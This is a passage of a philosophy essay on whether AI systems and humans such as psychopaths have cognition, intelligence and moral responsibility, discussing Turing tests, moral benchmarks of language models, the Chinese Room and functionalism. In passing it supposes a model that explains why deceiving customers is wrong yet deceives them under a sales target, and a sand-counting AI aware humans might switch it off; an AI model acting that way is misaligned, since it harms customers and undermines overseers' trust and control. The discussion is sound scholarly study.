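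The most charitable repair is to read "subset" as a claim about abilities, so that cognition is a bundle of abilities and intelligence is one of them. Being able to steer is part of being able to drive, so everyone who can drive can steer, but a child on a go-kart can steer and can't drive. Likewise, every cognitive being would be intelligent, but a machine could be intelligent without the other abilities. Because fewer beings meet a longer list of requirements, cognitive beings would be a subset of intelligent beings, even though intelligence is a subset of the abilities that make up cognition. On this reading, all their claims are compatible.

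*Defining and Exploring the Intelligence Space* (Rosenbloom, 2023) sets out a hierarchy of intelligence. Immediate intelligence, at the bottom, is choosing the best action given one's goals, memories and current information. Cumulative intelligence adds learning over a lifetime. Full-spectrum intelligence adds many more capacities, including self-awareness, language and feelings, and only this level involves understanding. Anything with full-spectrum intelligence also has immediate intelligence, but the reverse doesn't hold. Gounaris and Kosteletos can't use Rosenbloom's vocabulary to separate intelligence from cognition, however, because he calls anything with a mind a cognitive being and defines a mind by its function, which makes even his simplest intelligent agent cognitive.

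Gounaris and Kosteletos accuse Dennett's defenders of a tautology, namely that an entity is intelligent if it acts intelligently. They say that distinguishing intelligence from cognition would not rescue the defenders, because one is a subset of the other. This seems to require the reading on which all intelligent beings are cognitive (I⊆C). On the repaired reading, where cognition is the subset, "whatever acts intelligently is cognitive" is a substantive claim that might be false. Gounaris and Kosteletos then lose the charge of tautology, but they can still object that cognition doesn't follow from intelligence, which I⊆C would have ruled out.

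It is also doubtful that every cognitive being is intelligent. A newborn perceives and learns but achieves hardly any complex goals, and if enactivists are right that even a bacterium has the beginnings of cognition, the gap between cognition and intelligence is wider still. Gounaris and Kosteletos could answer that both properties come in degrees and that a little cognition requires only a little intelligence. This would fit their view that cognition varies in amount and in kind.

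Another passage seems inconsistent with their definition of intelligence. They write that matching a human's outputs in a given task is not enough to show that a machine is intelligent. But their definition suggests that it is enough if the task is a complex goal. Perhaps they mean "cognitive" here, as the surrounding discussion of Searle suggests. Or perhaps they mean that one task is too few, in which case Legg and Hutter would agree.

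### Cognition in language models

A large language model is a program that engineers train on enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and then usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. On the classical view there is little doubt that such a model has cognition, since it plainly computes over internal representations of some kind. Recent argument is mostly about whether those representations amount to understanding, and whether anything without a living body could understand.

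In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever make an unusually bold case that ChatGPT has cognition. They begin with ordinary descriptions of what it does, such as answering questions and making suggestions, and argue that these are literally true. They then add that answering a question implies knowing something, knowing implies believing, and acting implies intending. If these links hold, a system that really answers questions has a whole set of cognitive states. They reject the objection that a model lacks such states because it is "just" predicting words, and they argue that its mistakes don't rule out a mind any more than human mistakes do.

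The argument depends mostly on its starting point, the claim that ChatGPT answers questions. We say that a ticket machine "tells" us the price of a journey, but nobody infers that it believes anything. Cappelen and Dever reply that their claim isn't loose talk of this kind. The range of questions ChatGPT can answer gives them some support, but a critic who thinks that answering requires understanding will say that they have assumed what they needed to show.

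In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity corresponding to Texas between the question and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model was not just repeating a memorised phrase, and that it has an internal state that stands for Texas and affects its answer as such a state should. The experiment can't settle whether that state is about Texas in its own right or only because people wrote the text the model learned from.

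Bazac (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Like Humans; Humans Like AI*, proposes that AI could develop into a new cognitive entity because humans and AI systems both reason by analogy. This argument is much weaker, and she presents it with "a semi-joking smile". A shared process shows at most that machines have one of the abilities in the bundle.

Formosa and colleagues argue that current AI systems lack even the basic agency of a bacterium. They say that language models pursue objectives that designers set in advance, learn from fixed data, respond to prompts without learning from experience as it happens, and have no body that interacts with an environment. They also think it is circular to assume that more data or computing power will produce understanding.

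The point about learning is partly right, since a model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. But a model can pick up a new rule from examples within a conversation, and a model running as an agent, with tools and stored notes, can change its approach when an action fails. This adaptation is limited, but it is more than a mechanical response to a prompt.

Their point about objectives proves less than it seems to. The bacterium didn't choose survival as its goal any more than a model chose its training objective. The bacterium differs in that it has to keep itself going and will die if it fails. So the argument depends on the enactive claim that meaning requires something like this, which a defender of the classical view will reject. If meaning requires a living body, no language model qualifies, however well it performs, and no experiment like the one on Texas could count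 against the requirement. Formosa and colleagues may not intend anything so strict, since they leave open whether future artificial agents could act on goals without being conscious.

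## Intelligence as a condition of moral responsibility

Being intelligent, in the sense of being good at achieving complex goals, is not enough to make an agent morally responsible and so open to praise and blame. Suppose a program schedules operations for a group of hospitals better than any human planner. It postpones a heart operation for a week to free a theatre for three shorter ones, and the patient dies waiting. The program has data on theatres, surgeons and minutes but none on death, and an engineer could relabel the inputs and use it to schedule lorries. It doesn't know what it is doing in the sense that blame requires, and producing better timetables would not give it that knowledge.

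The program isn't very intelligent by Legg and Hutter's measure, since it can do only one thing. A system that could plan in any surroundings would have to know that people die and that delays can kill them, but it might not treat this as a reason to avoid a delay.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. He imagines an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. It could be better than any human at predicting events and making plans, and use these abilities only to count sand.

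The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire, but Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume. Even if some moral beliefs motivate people by themselves, an agent might have a desire strong enough to override those beliefs, or might be very intelligent without ever forming them. He allows exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that wanted to be stupid and could alter itself might not stay intelligent for long.

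Philosophers who think morality is a demand of reason will object that a fully rational agent would see that it ought not to let people die for the sake of a sand count. Bostrom can accept this, because by "intelligence" he means only skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner. The thesis is therefore easier to defend than it first appears, partly because Bostrom's definition of intelligence leaves out whatever might have tied intelligence to morality.

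The thesis also doesn't show that intelligence is insufficient for responsibility, because having a terrible goal is no excuse. We blame someone who poisons his aunt because he wants her money more than anything else, so the sand-counter's goal doesn't exempt it either. To show that intelligence is not sufficient, we need a possibility that Bostrom mentions only in passing, that a highly intelligent agent might lack "some faculty required for the full comprehension of the objective moral facts". A sand-counter that lived among humans would soon learn which acts make them angry, since angry humans might switch it off, but it might know this only as a fact about humans.

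### Psychopathy

People with psychopathy may be in a similar position. Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of empathy and guilt. It doesn't seem to involve low intelligence. *Neural networks underlying implicit and explicit moral evaluations in psychopathy*, a brain-imaging study of male prisoners, found no significant difference in IQ between the 28 men with high psychopathy scores (average 94.2) and the 32 with low scores (average 96.8).

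The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose 1941 book shaped the modern idea of psychopathy, compared the psychopath to a colour-blind person. In *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?*, Larsen (2020) quotes his description of a sharply intelligent person who can repeat the words and say that he understands, but cannot realise that he doesn't. If Cleckley was right, and if responsibility requires this kind of understanding, psychopaths show that intelligence is not sufficient for responsibility.

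Psychologists have looked for the impairment with a task they first used on children. They describe various kinds of misbehaviour and ask whether each would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Most children say that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it but that pulling hair is not. The first kind of rule is conventional and the second is moral. In 1995 James Blair gave the task to a small sample of imprisoned psychopaths and found that they did not reliably distinguish the two and, oddly, tended to treat all the rules as moral. Blair suggested that the prisoners claimed to take every rule seriously because they wanted to look reformed.

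Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to remove this incentive. They tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy, along with a comparison group outside prison. They told participants that half of the acts they would sort were wrong regardless of the rules, so participants could not simply call every act wrong. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did. They concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

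Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, thinks the new task measured something different from Blair's, because Blair had asked prisoners for their own view, whereas Aharoni and his colleagues asked them what normal people would think. An anthropologist can accurately report what a community considers sacred without sharing the belief. Aharoni and his colleagues also told the prisoners that exactly half of the acts belonged in each group, which made the task easier for anyone good at spotting patterns. Levy points out that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the answers, and that people with higher scores for the emotional component of psychopathy did worse.

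These criticisms weaken the case that psychopaths have moral knowledge, but they aren't evidence that psychopaths lack it. Blair's original result is hard to interpret as support for either view, because one might expect someone who sees no difference between moral and conventional rules to call them all conventional.

Research with other tasks has found only small differences. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy had a correlation of 0.16 with unusual decisions in dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, and of 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning on questionnaires. Squaring these correlations shows that psychopathy accounted for less than 3% of the variation in the decisions and about 1% in the reasoning. The larger correlation does not clearly indicate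 error, because the "unusual" decision was to sacrifice the one person, which is what a utilitarian would recommend.

Psychopaths might differ from other people more in what they are willing to do than in what they judge to be right. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, a study of 102 students, psychopathic traits predicted what the students said they would do in a dilemma but not what they judged acceptable. The results were less clear-cut in a study of American online workers described in the review *Beyond Trolleyology*. The study compared people's own standards with their beliefs about society's standards and found signs that psychopathy is related to both.

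Larsen thinks researchers have been testing too strong a theory. They assumed that psychopaths have no emotions and so should fail completely at moral judgment, but psychopaths may have weakened emotions and only somewhat distorted moral judgment, which fits the small correlations. This also makes psychopaths a less clear counterexample, since a person whose moral judgment is somewhat distorted might still be largely responsible.

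Philosophers who would blame psychopaths give two main reasons. First, a psychopath knows that the law and other people forbid what he does, and this may be enough to blame him even if he can't see why they forbid it. Second, his acts show complete disregard for his victims, and blame is a response to disregard. Attributionists find the second reason persuasive.

Levy rejects both. Many conventional rules matter only because of the moral reasons behind them. Jumping a queue is wrong partly because the people in it have planned around waiting their turn. To someone who can't appreciate such reasons, the rule seems arbitrary, and breaking it seems no worse than breaking a rule of fashion. As for disregard, Levy argues that the attitude an act expresses depends on what the agent intends and is aware of. He thinks some psychopaths have such difficulty with "mental time travel" (re-experiencing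 one's past and imagining one's future) that they can't grasp what makes a person valuable. They can intentionally harm a person, but they can't intend it as harm to a person. Levy concludes that their acts express at most what ours express when we harm an animal that is not a person, and that we should excuse them very largely, though not necessarily completely.

This conclusion is hard to reconcile with some of what psychopaths do. A swindler who spends months winning a widow's trust has to know a lot about her plans and what she fears losing. Levy could say that the swindler uses these facts without seeing that they matter, but an attributionist will reply that this failure is exactly what is so bad about him. They disagree about whether a person who cannot see the worth of others shows them ill will or is incapable of showing it, and further sorting tasks are unlikely to settle that.

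Even if psychopaths are fully responsible, it doesn't follow that intelligence makes them so. They also have desires and relationships, and they know what it is like to be hurt. A machine could match their intelligence and lack all of these.

### Children and adults with intellectual disabilities

Finding unintelligent beings that nobody blames does not show that intelligence is necessary for responsibility, because they may lack other relevant traits too. Ivy, for example, lacks almost everything else that might matter. Young children are a better test, but they also differ from adults in self-control and experience. Levy reports that children as young as three can tell many moral rules from conventional ones. We still don't hold three-year-olds fully responsible, so this ability is not sufficient for full responsibility.

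Gifted children help separate intelligence from age. An eight-year-old who can do university mathematics is much more intelligent than her classmates by most measures. If she pushes her brother off a swing, her parents might expect her to follow a longer explanation of why she shouldn't have, but they would hardly blame her as they would an adult. She presumably lacks experience of other people and control over her temper.

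Adults with mild intellectual disabilities have low IQs, usually between about 50 and 70, but they have lived as long as other adults, and many have jobs and families. In *Responsibility and Disability* (2009), David Shoemaker compared them with psychopaths. He observed that people who know adults with mild intellectual disabilities generally treat them as members of the moral community, though perhaps not full ones, while those who work with psychopaths tend to place psychopaths outside it. He attributed the difference to the capacity for a kind of empathy that lets someone take another person's complaint as a reason. For example, a man who struggles to read a bus timetable may understand very well that he has hurt his sister and be sorry for it.

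If Shoemaker is right, ranking people by responsibility would not give the same order as ranking them by IQ. The evidence about psychopaths is too weak to establish this firmly. But the other half of his comparison, that a person well below average in intelligence can still be someone we can reasonably blame and forgive, doesn't depend on that evidence.

American law can hold people with intellectual disabilities responsible for their crimes, but it treats them as less culpable. Daryl Atkins, whose measured IQ was 59, was one of two men who robbed and killed an airman in Virginia in 1996. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution forbids the execution of people with intellectual disabilities. The majority accepted that such people often know right from wrong and are fit to stand trial, but said that they have a reduced ability to process information,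 learn from experience, reason logically, control impulses and understand other people's reactions. It held that these limitations reduce personal culpability but "do not warrant an exemption from criminal sanctions". Justice Antonin Scalia objected in his dissent that culpability also depends on how depraved the crime was, and that juries could weigh a defendant's disability case by case.

The decision concerned the harshest punishment the law allows, so it doesn't establish how much blame anyone deserves for a broken promise. Its list of abilities is more useful. Logical reasoning is close to intelligence in the ordinary sense, but controlling impulses belongs with control, and understanding people's reactions is part of what Shoemaker means by empathy. The majority therefore gave several reasons for reduced culpability, and the ruling isn't evidence that culpability rises and falls with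 IQ alone.

These cases suggest three possible views of how intelligence relates to responsibility. A person might need a small amount of intelligence to be responsible, and any more might make no difference. Responsibility might instead increase steadily with intelligence. Or intelligence might matter only because it helps people understand moral reasons.

| Case | Low threshold | Sliding scale | Moral understanding |
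| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A brilliant adult and an average adult tell the same lie | equally responsible | the brilliant one is more responsible | equally responsible if both see why it is wrong |
| An adult with a mild intellectual disability hits someone | fully responsible if above the threshold | less responsible | responsible if he sees why it is wrong |
| The same adult signs a form that helps a fraudster | fully responsible if above the threshold | less responsible | probably not responsible if he can't follow the scheme |
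| A psychopath with an average IQ hurts someone | fully responsible | as responsible as an average adult | less responsible if his understanding is impaired |

The sliding scale wrongly implies that a brilliant liar is more to blame than a less intelligent one merely because she is cleverer. We might blame her more if she foresaw harm that the other liar could not have foreseen, but that would be because of what she knew about this particular lie.

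The low threshold does better with ordinary adults, but it treats hitting someone and signing the form alike. More plausibly, the intelligence a person needs depends on the act. A person needs very little to see what is wrong with hitting someone, but may need much more to see what is wrong with a complicated investment scheme. The moral understanding view explains this difference. On this view, some intelligence is still necessary, since no one can understand a reason without being able to think about it, but responsibility doesn't begin at a single IQ or benchmark score.

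If moral responsibility required people to appreciate the reasons against what they do, we would have to excuse many wrongdoers, including some we blame. The most defensible version of this condition requires only the capacity for moral understanding, so we can still blame people who have the capacity but fail to use it.

### Right answers without understanding

Moral understanding is a grasp of why an act is right or wrong, and a person can have reliably correct moral opinions without it. Suppose Nora asks her aunt, who has excellent judgment, about every moral question that comes up. The aunt tells her to return a wallet, to keep a friend's secret and to report a colleague who is stealing medicine. Nora always believes her and does as she says. Nora's verdicts are as good as her aunt's, and since she has excellent grounds for trusting her aunt, many philosophers would say she knows they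 are correct.

Nora may still have no idea why she should keep the friend's secret but not the colleague's. Alison Hills treats understanding why something is right or wrong as a set of abilities. Someone with this understanding can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, draw the right conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in a similar case where the reasons are slightly different. If Nora's friend revealed that he was planning to hurt someone, Nora would have to phone her aunt again, whereas a person who understood why she had been keeping the secret would see that the reason no longer held.

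Deferring to a good adviser isn't always a fault. A nurse who has never faced a certain kind of decision may do well to ask a more experienced colleague, and some philosophers think people deserve credit for deferring out of a sincere wish to do right. Nora is also still responsible when she defers. If her aunt told her to empty a neighbour's bank account, we would expect her to refuse, because she is an adult who can think about it herself. Someone who could defer but never grasp a moral reason would be in a different position. He could be dependable for years and then do something dreadful on bad advice, because he had no way of noticing that the advice was bad.

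Levy describes psychopaths as people who have picked up the pattern in how others use words like "wrong". This would make them rather like Nora, with a whole society in the aunt's place. There is a similar risk that language models pick up the pattern without understanding the words, since they learn from the writing of people who did understand them.

### Moral tests of language models

*Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) reviews early attempts to test the morals of language models with questions that psychologists wrote for humans. In one, researchers adapted the Defining Issues Test, in which people read a dilemma and rank the considerations that bear on it. They reported that GPT-4 scored within the range of graduate students. Dai objects that even if a model's answers match a human's, we can't assume that the model is like human agents in other ways.

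Research on psychopathy supports her caution. Marshall and colleagues found that psychopaths differ only slightly from other people on questionnaires including the Defining Issues Test. Either psychopaths have nearly normal moral understanding or the test is poor at detecting its absence. If the test is poor, a high score is weak evidence that GPT-4 has moral understanding. The test also supplies the moral considerations, so test-takers do not have to think of any themselves.

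Newer tests examine models' reasoning more closely. In *MoReBench* (2025), Chiu and colleagues gave models 1,000 moral scenarios and graded how they reached their answers. Experts had written more than 23,000 criteria for what good reasoning about the scenarios should include or avoid, such as identifying the relevant considerations, weighing trade-offs and giving advice that someone could act on. Neither a model's size nor its scores in mathematics, coding and science predicted its performance well. This is some evidence that moral reasoning doesn't automatically improve with other kinds of intelligence, but it falls far short of showing that the two can vary independently.

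A model could do well on such criteria by mentioning every consideration an expert would expect and then reaching a verdict that didn't depend on any of them. One way to check for this is to reword the question while keeping the dilemma the same. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with 474 people on dilemmas worded so that "yes" sometimes meant acting and sometimes meant not acting. Most of the models leaned towards "no" under both wordings, so their advice could reverse when only the question had changed. The human participants did not have this bias. The models also favoured inaction more strongly than people did. The paper also compared versions of models from before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and identified this training as the likely source of both biases.

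A model whose verdict changes with the phrasing can't be basing it entirely on the moral reasons it gives, so we can't take its justification as an account of why it answered as it did. The model may still have some grasp of those reasons, since people are also swayed by how a choice is put to them, though not in this particular way.

Understanding also requires noticing which facts matter without being told. Kilov and colleagues tested this in *Discerning What Matters* (2025) by comparing six leading models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. They scored all three groups on whether they identified the morally relevant features of a case, weighed them, connected them to reasons, reached a coherent judgment and recognised when they needed more information. On standard short cases, the models generally did better than the ordinary people. When the researchers wrote new cases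 that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant details, several of the models did significantly worse than people.

In the standard cases, the relevant details had already been picked out. A typical dilemma describes five people on a railway track and very little else, so everything in it is likely to matter. In real life, the hospital scheduler would have to notice one line about a patient's heart in a long file about beds and staffing. Companies have since replaced the models in these studies, and newer ones may well be better at noticing such details.

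*On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler, 2025) concludes that existing AI systems have only a minimal level of the moral competence that moral agency requires. Semler argues that they lack both moral understanding and responsiveness to moral reasons, but thinks artificial moral agents are possible in principle. The mixed results fit her view of the models available when she was writing. Her view would be harder to defend if later models explained their verdicts well, kept them when only the wording changed, and revised them when a morally relevant fact changed.

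How much such results could prove depends on what understanding is. If Hills is right that understanding is a set of abilities, then a model's showing them reliably in unfamiliar cases would be good evidence that it understands, and a sceptic would have to say which ability was missing. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, by contrast, thinks that really believing murder to be wrong involves a disposition to feel disapproval of it, as Larsen explains, and no written test could establish that a model has feelings.

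Written answers also don't show what a model would do. The students with psychopathic traits judged the dilemmas much as others did but said they would choose differently. A model could likewise explain very well why deceiving customers is wrong, then deceive them when running a shop with a sales target. Researchers can find out whether it would only by having it run a shop, or a convincing simulation of one, and observing what it does.

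## Equivalence to humans in behaviour, function or nature

Suppose a human courier cuts across a pavement to save time and knocks down a pedestrian. The next day a delivery robot does the same thing. We blame the courier, and if the robot is just like him, it seems arbitrary to let it off. This is a parity argument, and it has two premises:

1. If two agents are alike in every respect relevant to responsibility, then either both are responsible for doing the same thing or neither is.
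2. The robot is like the courier in every relevant respect.

If the courier is responsible and the robot is like the courier in every relevant respect, the robot must be responsible too. This conclusion follows from the premises, and hardly anyone would reject the first premise, that like cases should be judged alike. The dispute is about which differences are relevant. Whether the robot knew that somebody was there is relevant, unlike the fact that it has six wheels.

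The second premise could mean that the robot behaves as the courier does, that it is functionally equivalent to him, or that it is the same kind of being. Functional equivalence means that the robot has internal states with the same causes and effects as the courier's beliefs, aims and regrets, whatever those states are made of. Equivalence in behaviour is the easiest to establish, because we can watch what the robot does, but it also leaves the most room for a critic to say that something relevant is missing.

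### The Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "can machines think?" with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and has to say which is the human. The machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell. Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this prediction was not the pass mark.

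Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, reported the first good evidence of a machine passing the three-party Turing test. They recruited 126 students and 158 online workers, who played 1,023 games of up to five minutes. They told the model to convince the judge that it was human, and in some games they also gave it the persona of a shy young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. They included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the judges were paying attention.

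| System | Persona | How often judges picked it as the human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% |
| ELIZA | no | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% |

Judges chose GPT-4.5 with its persona over the real person significantly more often than the 50% expected from guessing. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds 15-minute games with the newer GPT-5 and reports that three systems in total were chosen at least 50% of the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a pass in Finnish, though only 36 people completed the experiment.

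The judges mostly made small talk. Half of the games included questions about opinions, feelings or experiences, and only 12% tested knowledge or reasoning. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" instead of intelligence.

Passing for human can't be what makes an agent responsible. GPT-4.5 passed for human 36% of the time without a description of a character in its instructions, and 73% of the time with one. If passing for human made an agent responsible, the model would have become responsible when the description was added and stopped being responsible when it was removed.

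Judges can also miss real differences. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) had people and GPT models answer questions about short stories involving lies, irony or misunderstandings. They then showed more than 3,800 people pairs of answers, one from a human and one from a model. When the model was GPT-5, people did only slightly better than chance at picking out the human answer. GPT-5 did far better as a judge, and a simple statistical model separated the two sources with over 92% accuracy, using features such as typos and punctuation. But many of the differences a perfect judge could detect, such as those in punctuation, have no bearing on blame.

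### Moral Turing tests

A test restricted to moral questions might be more relevant to moral responsibility. Colin Allen and his colleagues proposed one in 2000, in which a machine passes if judges can't tell its moral answers from a human's. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) explains that a machine could fail this test by giving noticeably better answers than people do. In a comparative version, the machine passes if judges rate its answers as morally at least as good as the human's.

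Language models do well on this standard. According to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), people in a 2024 experiment found GPT-4's moral evaluations more rational, trustworthy and intelligent than those from humans, although they could recognise GPT-4's evaluations by their lower emotional engagement. In *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), Garcia, Qian and Palminteri found that their 230 participants also preferred the models' moral assessments, but were less likely to agree with an assessment if they believed a machine had written it.

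These results show whose answers people like, but a high score on the comparative test is neither necessary nor sufficient for responsibility. A bigoted courier would score badly, and we would still blame him for riding at someone he despised. Nora, who phones her aunt with every moral question, would score very well without understanding the answers.

### Block's table

Ned Block's lookup table is the standard counterexample to the idea that anything that converses intelligently must be intelligent. Block imagines that programmers list every sensible conversation that could take place within some time limit. Whenever a judge types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything the two have typed so far, and sends the next line. It would pass any Turing test of that length. Block concludes that the machine has no intelligence and that all the intelligence in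 its replies belongs to the programmers.

The same seems true of blame. A machine that hurts someone may answer "No, and I'm so sorry" when she asks whether it meant to, but a programmer wrote that apology before she was hurt.

Nobody could build Block's table. An alphabet of 30 symbols gives 30^1000, or about 10^1477, strings of 1,000 characters, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Even if only a tiny fraction of the strings made sense, the list would be far too long. The example still refutes the claim that behaving like a responsible person is all there is to being one, because that claim covers every possible machine. It is a weaker objection to the claim that behaviour is good evidence of being a responsible person, since a real machine that talks sensibly about almost anything can't be using Block's table and must rely on a more sophisticated process.

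### Other minds

Gounaris and Kosteletos ask how anyone could know that a machine has mental states. Philosophers call this the problem of other minds, and it applies to people too, since I can see someone wince but can't observe their regret.

John Danaher uses this fact to defend behavioural evidence in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020). He argues that if a robot consistently behaves like beings whose moral status we accept, we should accept that it has the same status. He allows that inner experiences may be what ultimately matters, but argues that we can only judge them by behaviour, so we shouldn't demand more from a robot than from our neighbours. Danaher is mainly discussing whether we can wrong a robot, but someone could make the same argument about whether a robot regrets what it did or meant to do it.

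We have more evidence in the case of other people. They have brains and bodies like ours and learned the word "sorry" much as we did. I know that I usually feel regret when I apologise, so it is reasonable to think they do too. Danaher's supporters can reply that we would hardly stop blaming an old friend for his betrayals if we found something strange in his skull. That may be true, but we would want to know how it got there and why it made him talk as he did.

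A language model learns from the writing of people who feel regret, so it could produce a moving apology whether or not it has any regret. Similarly, in Jones and Bergen's games, questions about human experiences were among the least effective ways to identify the machine, perhaps because training text contains so many descriptions of experiences such as being in love.

Some invented figures show how training on human text weakens an apology as evidence of regret. Suppose that 80% of couriers who regret an accident apologise, and that 20% of those who don't regret it apologise anyway. An apology is then four times as likely from a courier who feels regret, so if we began 50% sure that he felt it, we should now be 80% sure. Now suppose a language model controls the robot and apologises after 95% of accidents whether or not the robot feels regret, because that is what people do in the text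 it learned from. If we began at 50% again, the apology should leave us there, because it is no evidence either for or against the robot's regret.

Behaviour that the training text doesn't explain so easily would be better evidence. For example, the robot might start taking a slower route past the place where it hit someone, even though it makes fewer deliveries as a result and nobody has told it to. Researchers could also get evidence about function from a model's internal states. In the experiment on the capital of Texas, researchers changed a language model's answer by replacing one internal state with another. They could similarly look for a state that arises when a model has caused harm, and test whether changing it affects what the model does next as well as how it words its apology.

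### Functionalism

Functionalists hold that a mental state is a belief or a regret because of the role it plays. Machine functionalism, an early version developed by Hilary Putnam in the 1960s, compares mental states to the states of a computing machine. A drinks machine that charges two coins is a simple example of such a machine.

| Current state | What happens when someone inserts a coin |
| --- | --- |
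| A | It releases nothing and goes into state B |
| B | It releases a drink and goes into state A |

State B is whatever makes the next coin release a drink, whether that is the position of a lever or a charge in a chip. Similarly, regret might be a state that typically arises when someone believes she has done wrong, and that makes her want to put things right and avoid repeating the wrong. On this view, if the robot has such a state, it has regret.

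Gounaris and Kosteletos object that functionalists argue in a circle, because they can't describe the functions without using mental terms. My description of regret does mention believing and wanting. But the table defines states A and B even though the description of each mentions the other. According to the table, there are two states, *x* and *y*, such that a coin in *x* releases nothing and leads to *y*, and a coin in *y* releases a drink and leads to *x*. David Lewis showed how to treat a whole psychological theory in this way, replacing every mental term with a variable and keeping only the words for inputs and outputs. This answers the charge of circularity, but nobody has written a psychological theory detailed enough to determine whether a particular robot has regret.

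Gounaris and Kosteletos also say that functionalism focuses solely on inputs and outputs, but that description is closer to behaviourism. A functionalist can deny that Block's machine regrets anything, because a list of conversations contains no state that plays the functional role of regret.

Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein (2024), in *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, use "functionalist" in another sense, for the view that responsibility is a role society assigns to encourage good behaviour. A robot could occupy such a role without states like ours. This view resembles Schlick's forward-looking theory and is open to Wallace's objection to that theory.

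### The Chinese Room and absent qualia

In Searle's Chinese Room argument (1980), a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, copies out other shapes as the rulebook instructs, and passes them back. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle argues that a computer is in the same position, because it too only follows rules for handling symbols.

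Suppose someone passes in a note asking whether a certain mushroom is safe to eat. The man copies out the characters for "yes", and she eats it and dies. He isn't to blame, because he had no idea what the question was. If he is like a computer running a program, it seems the computer wouldn't be to blame either.

Defenders of machine understanding answer with what Searle called the systems reply. They argue that the man is only one part of the room, like a component in a computer, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Gounaris and Kosteletos report that Dennett takes this view. Searle responded that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system but still wouldn't understand Chinese.

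This response is less decisive than it looks. If the man has memorised the rules, then two sets of abilities share one brain. He gives sensible answers about the mushroom's gills when asked in Chinese, but has no idea what the questioner means when asked about it in English. A defender can say that the Chinese-speaking system understands although the man doesn't. Searle found this absurd, as do many readers, but it is hard to say what else is wrong with it. Gounaris and Kosteletos therefore go too far when they conclude from the Chinese Room that "machines do not understand". The example does support their more cautious claim that a machine's understanding doesn't obviously follow from its outputs.

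Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way pain hurts. Block argued that something could be functionally like a person and have no qualia. He imagined the population of China connected by radio, with each person doing the job of one brain cell, so that together they control an artificial body for an hour. This system would have states that play the role of pain, but it is hard to believe that there would be any pain beyond what individual citizens feel. Two people could also be functionally alike but have inverted qualia, so that one experiences on seeing red what the other experiences on seeing green.

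Inverted colours wouldn't affect responsibility, because a courier who ran a red light would know that it meant "stop", however it looked to him. Absent qualia are a more serious problem, but only if an agent has to feel something to be responsible. Dennett rejects the notion of qualia, and Gounaris and Kosteletos reply that a criterion for moral status shouldn't depend on such an unsettled question. Their objection is fair against anyone who wants a quick test, but it doesn't show that functional equivalence leaves out anything that matters for blame.

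### The halting problem

Gounaris and Kosteletos also argue from mathematics. They say that functionalists assume thought is computation, but that computation has limits, as Turing showed with the halting problem. The problem is to find a program that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop or run for ever on any given input.

Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program would stop on that input. Suppose there were such a program, H. We could then write another program, D, which reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text. D runs for ever if H's answer is that the program would stop, and stops if H's answer is that it would run for ever. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D.

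No computer can always tell whether a program will stop, but this separates computers from people only if people can. There is no good evidence that they can. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A simple program can check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first exception. Anyone who could always tell whether a program will stop could have settled the conjecture when Christian Goldbach proposed it in 1742, but mathematicians are still working on it.

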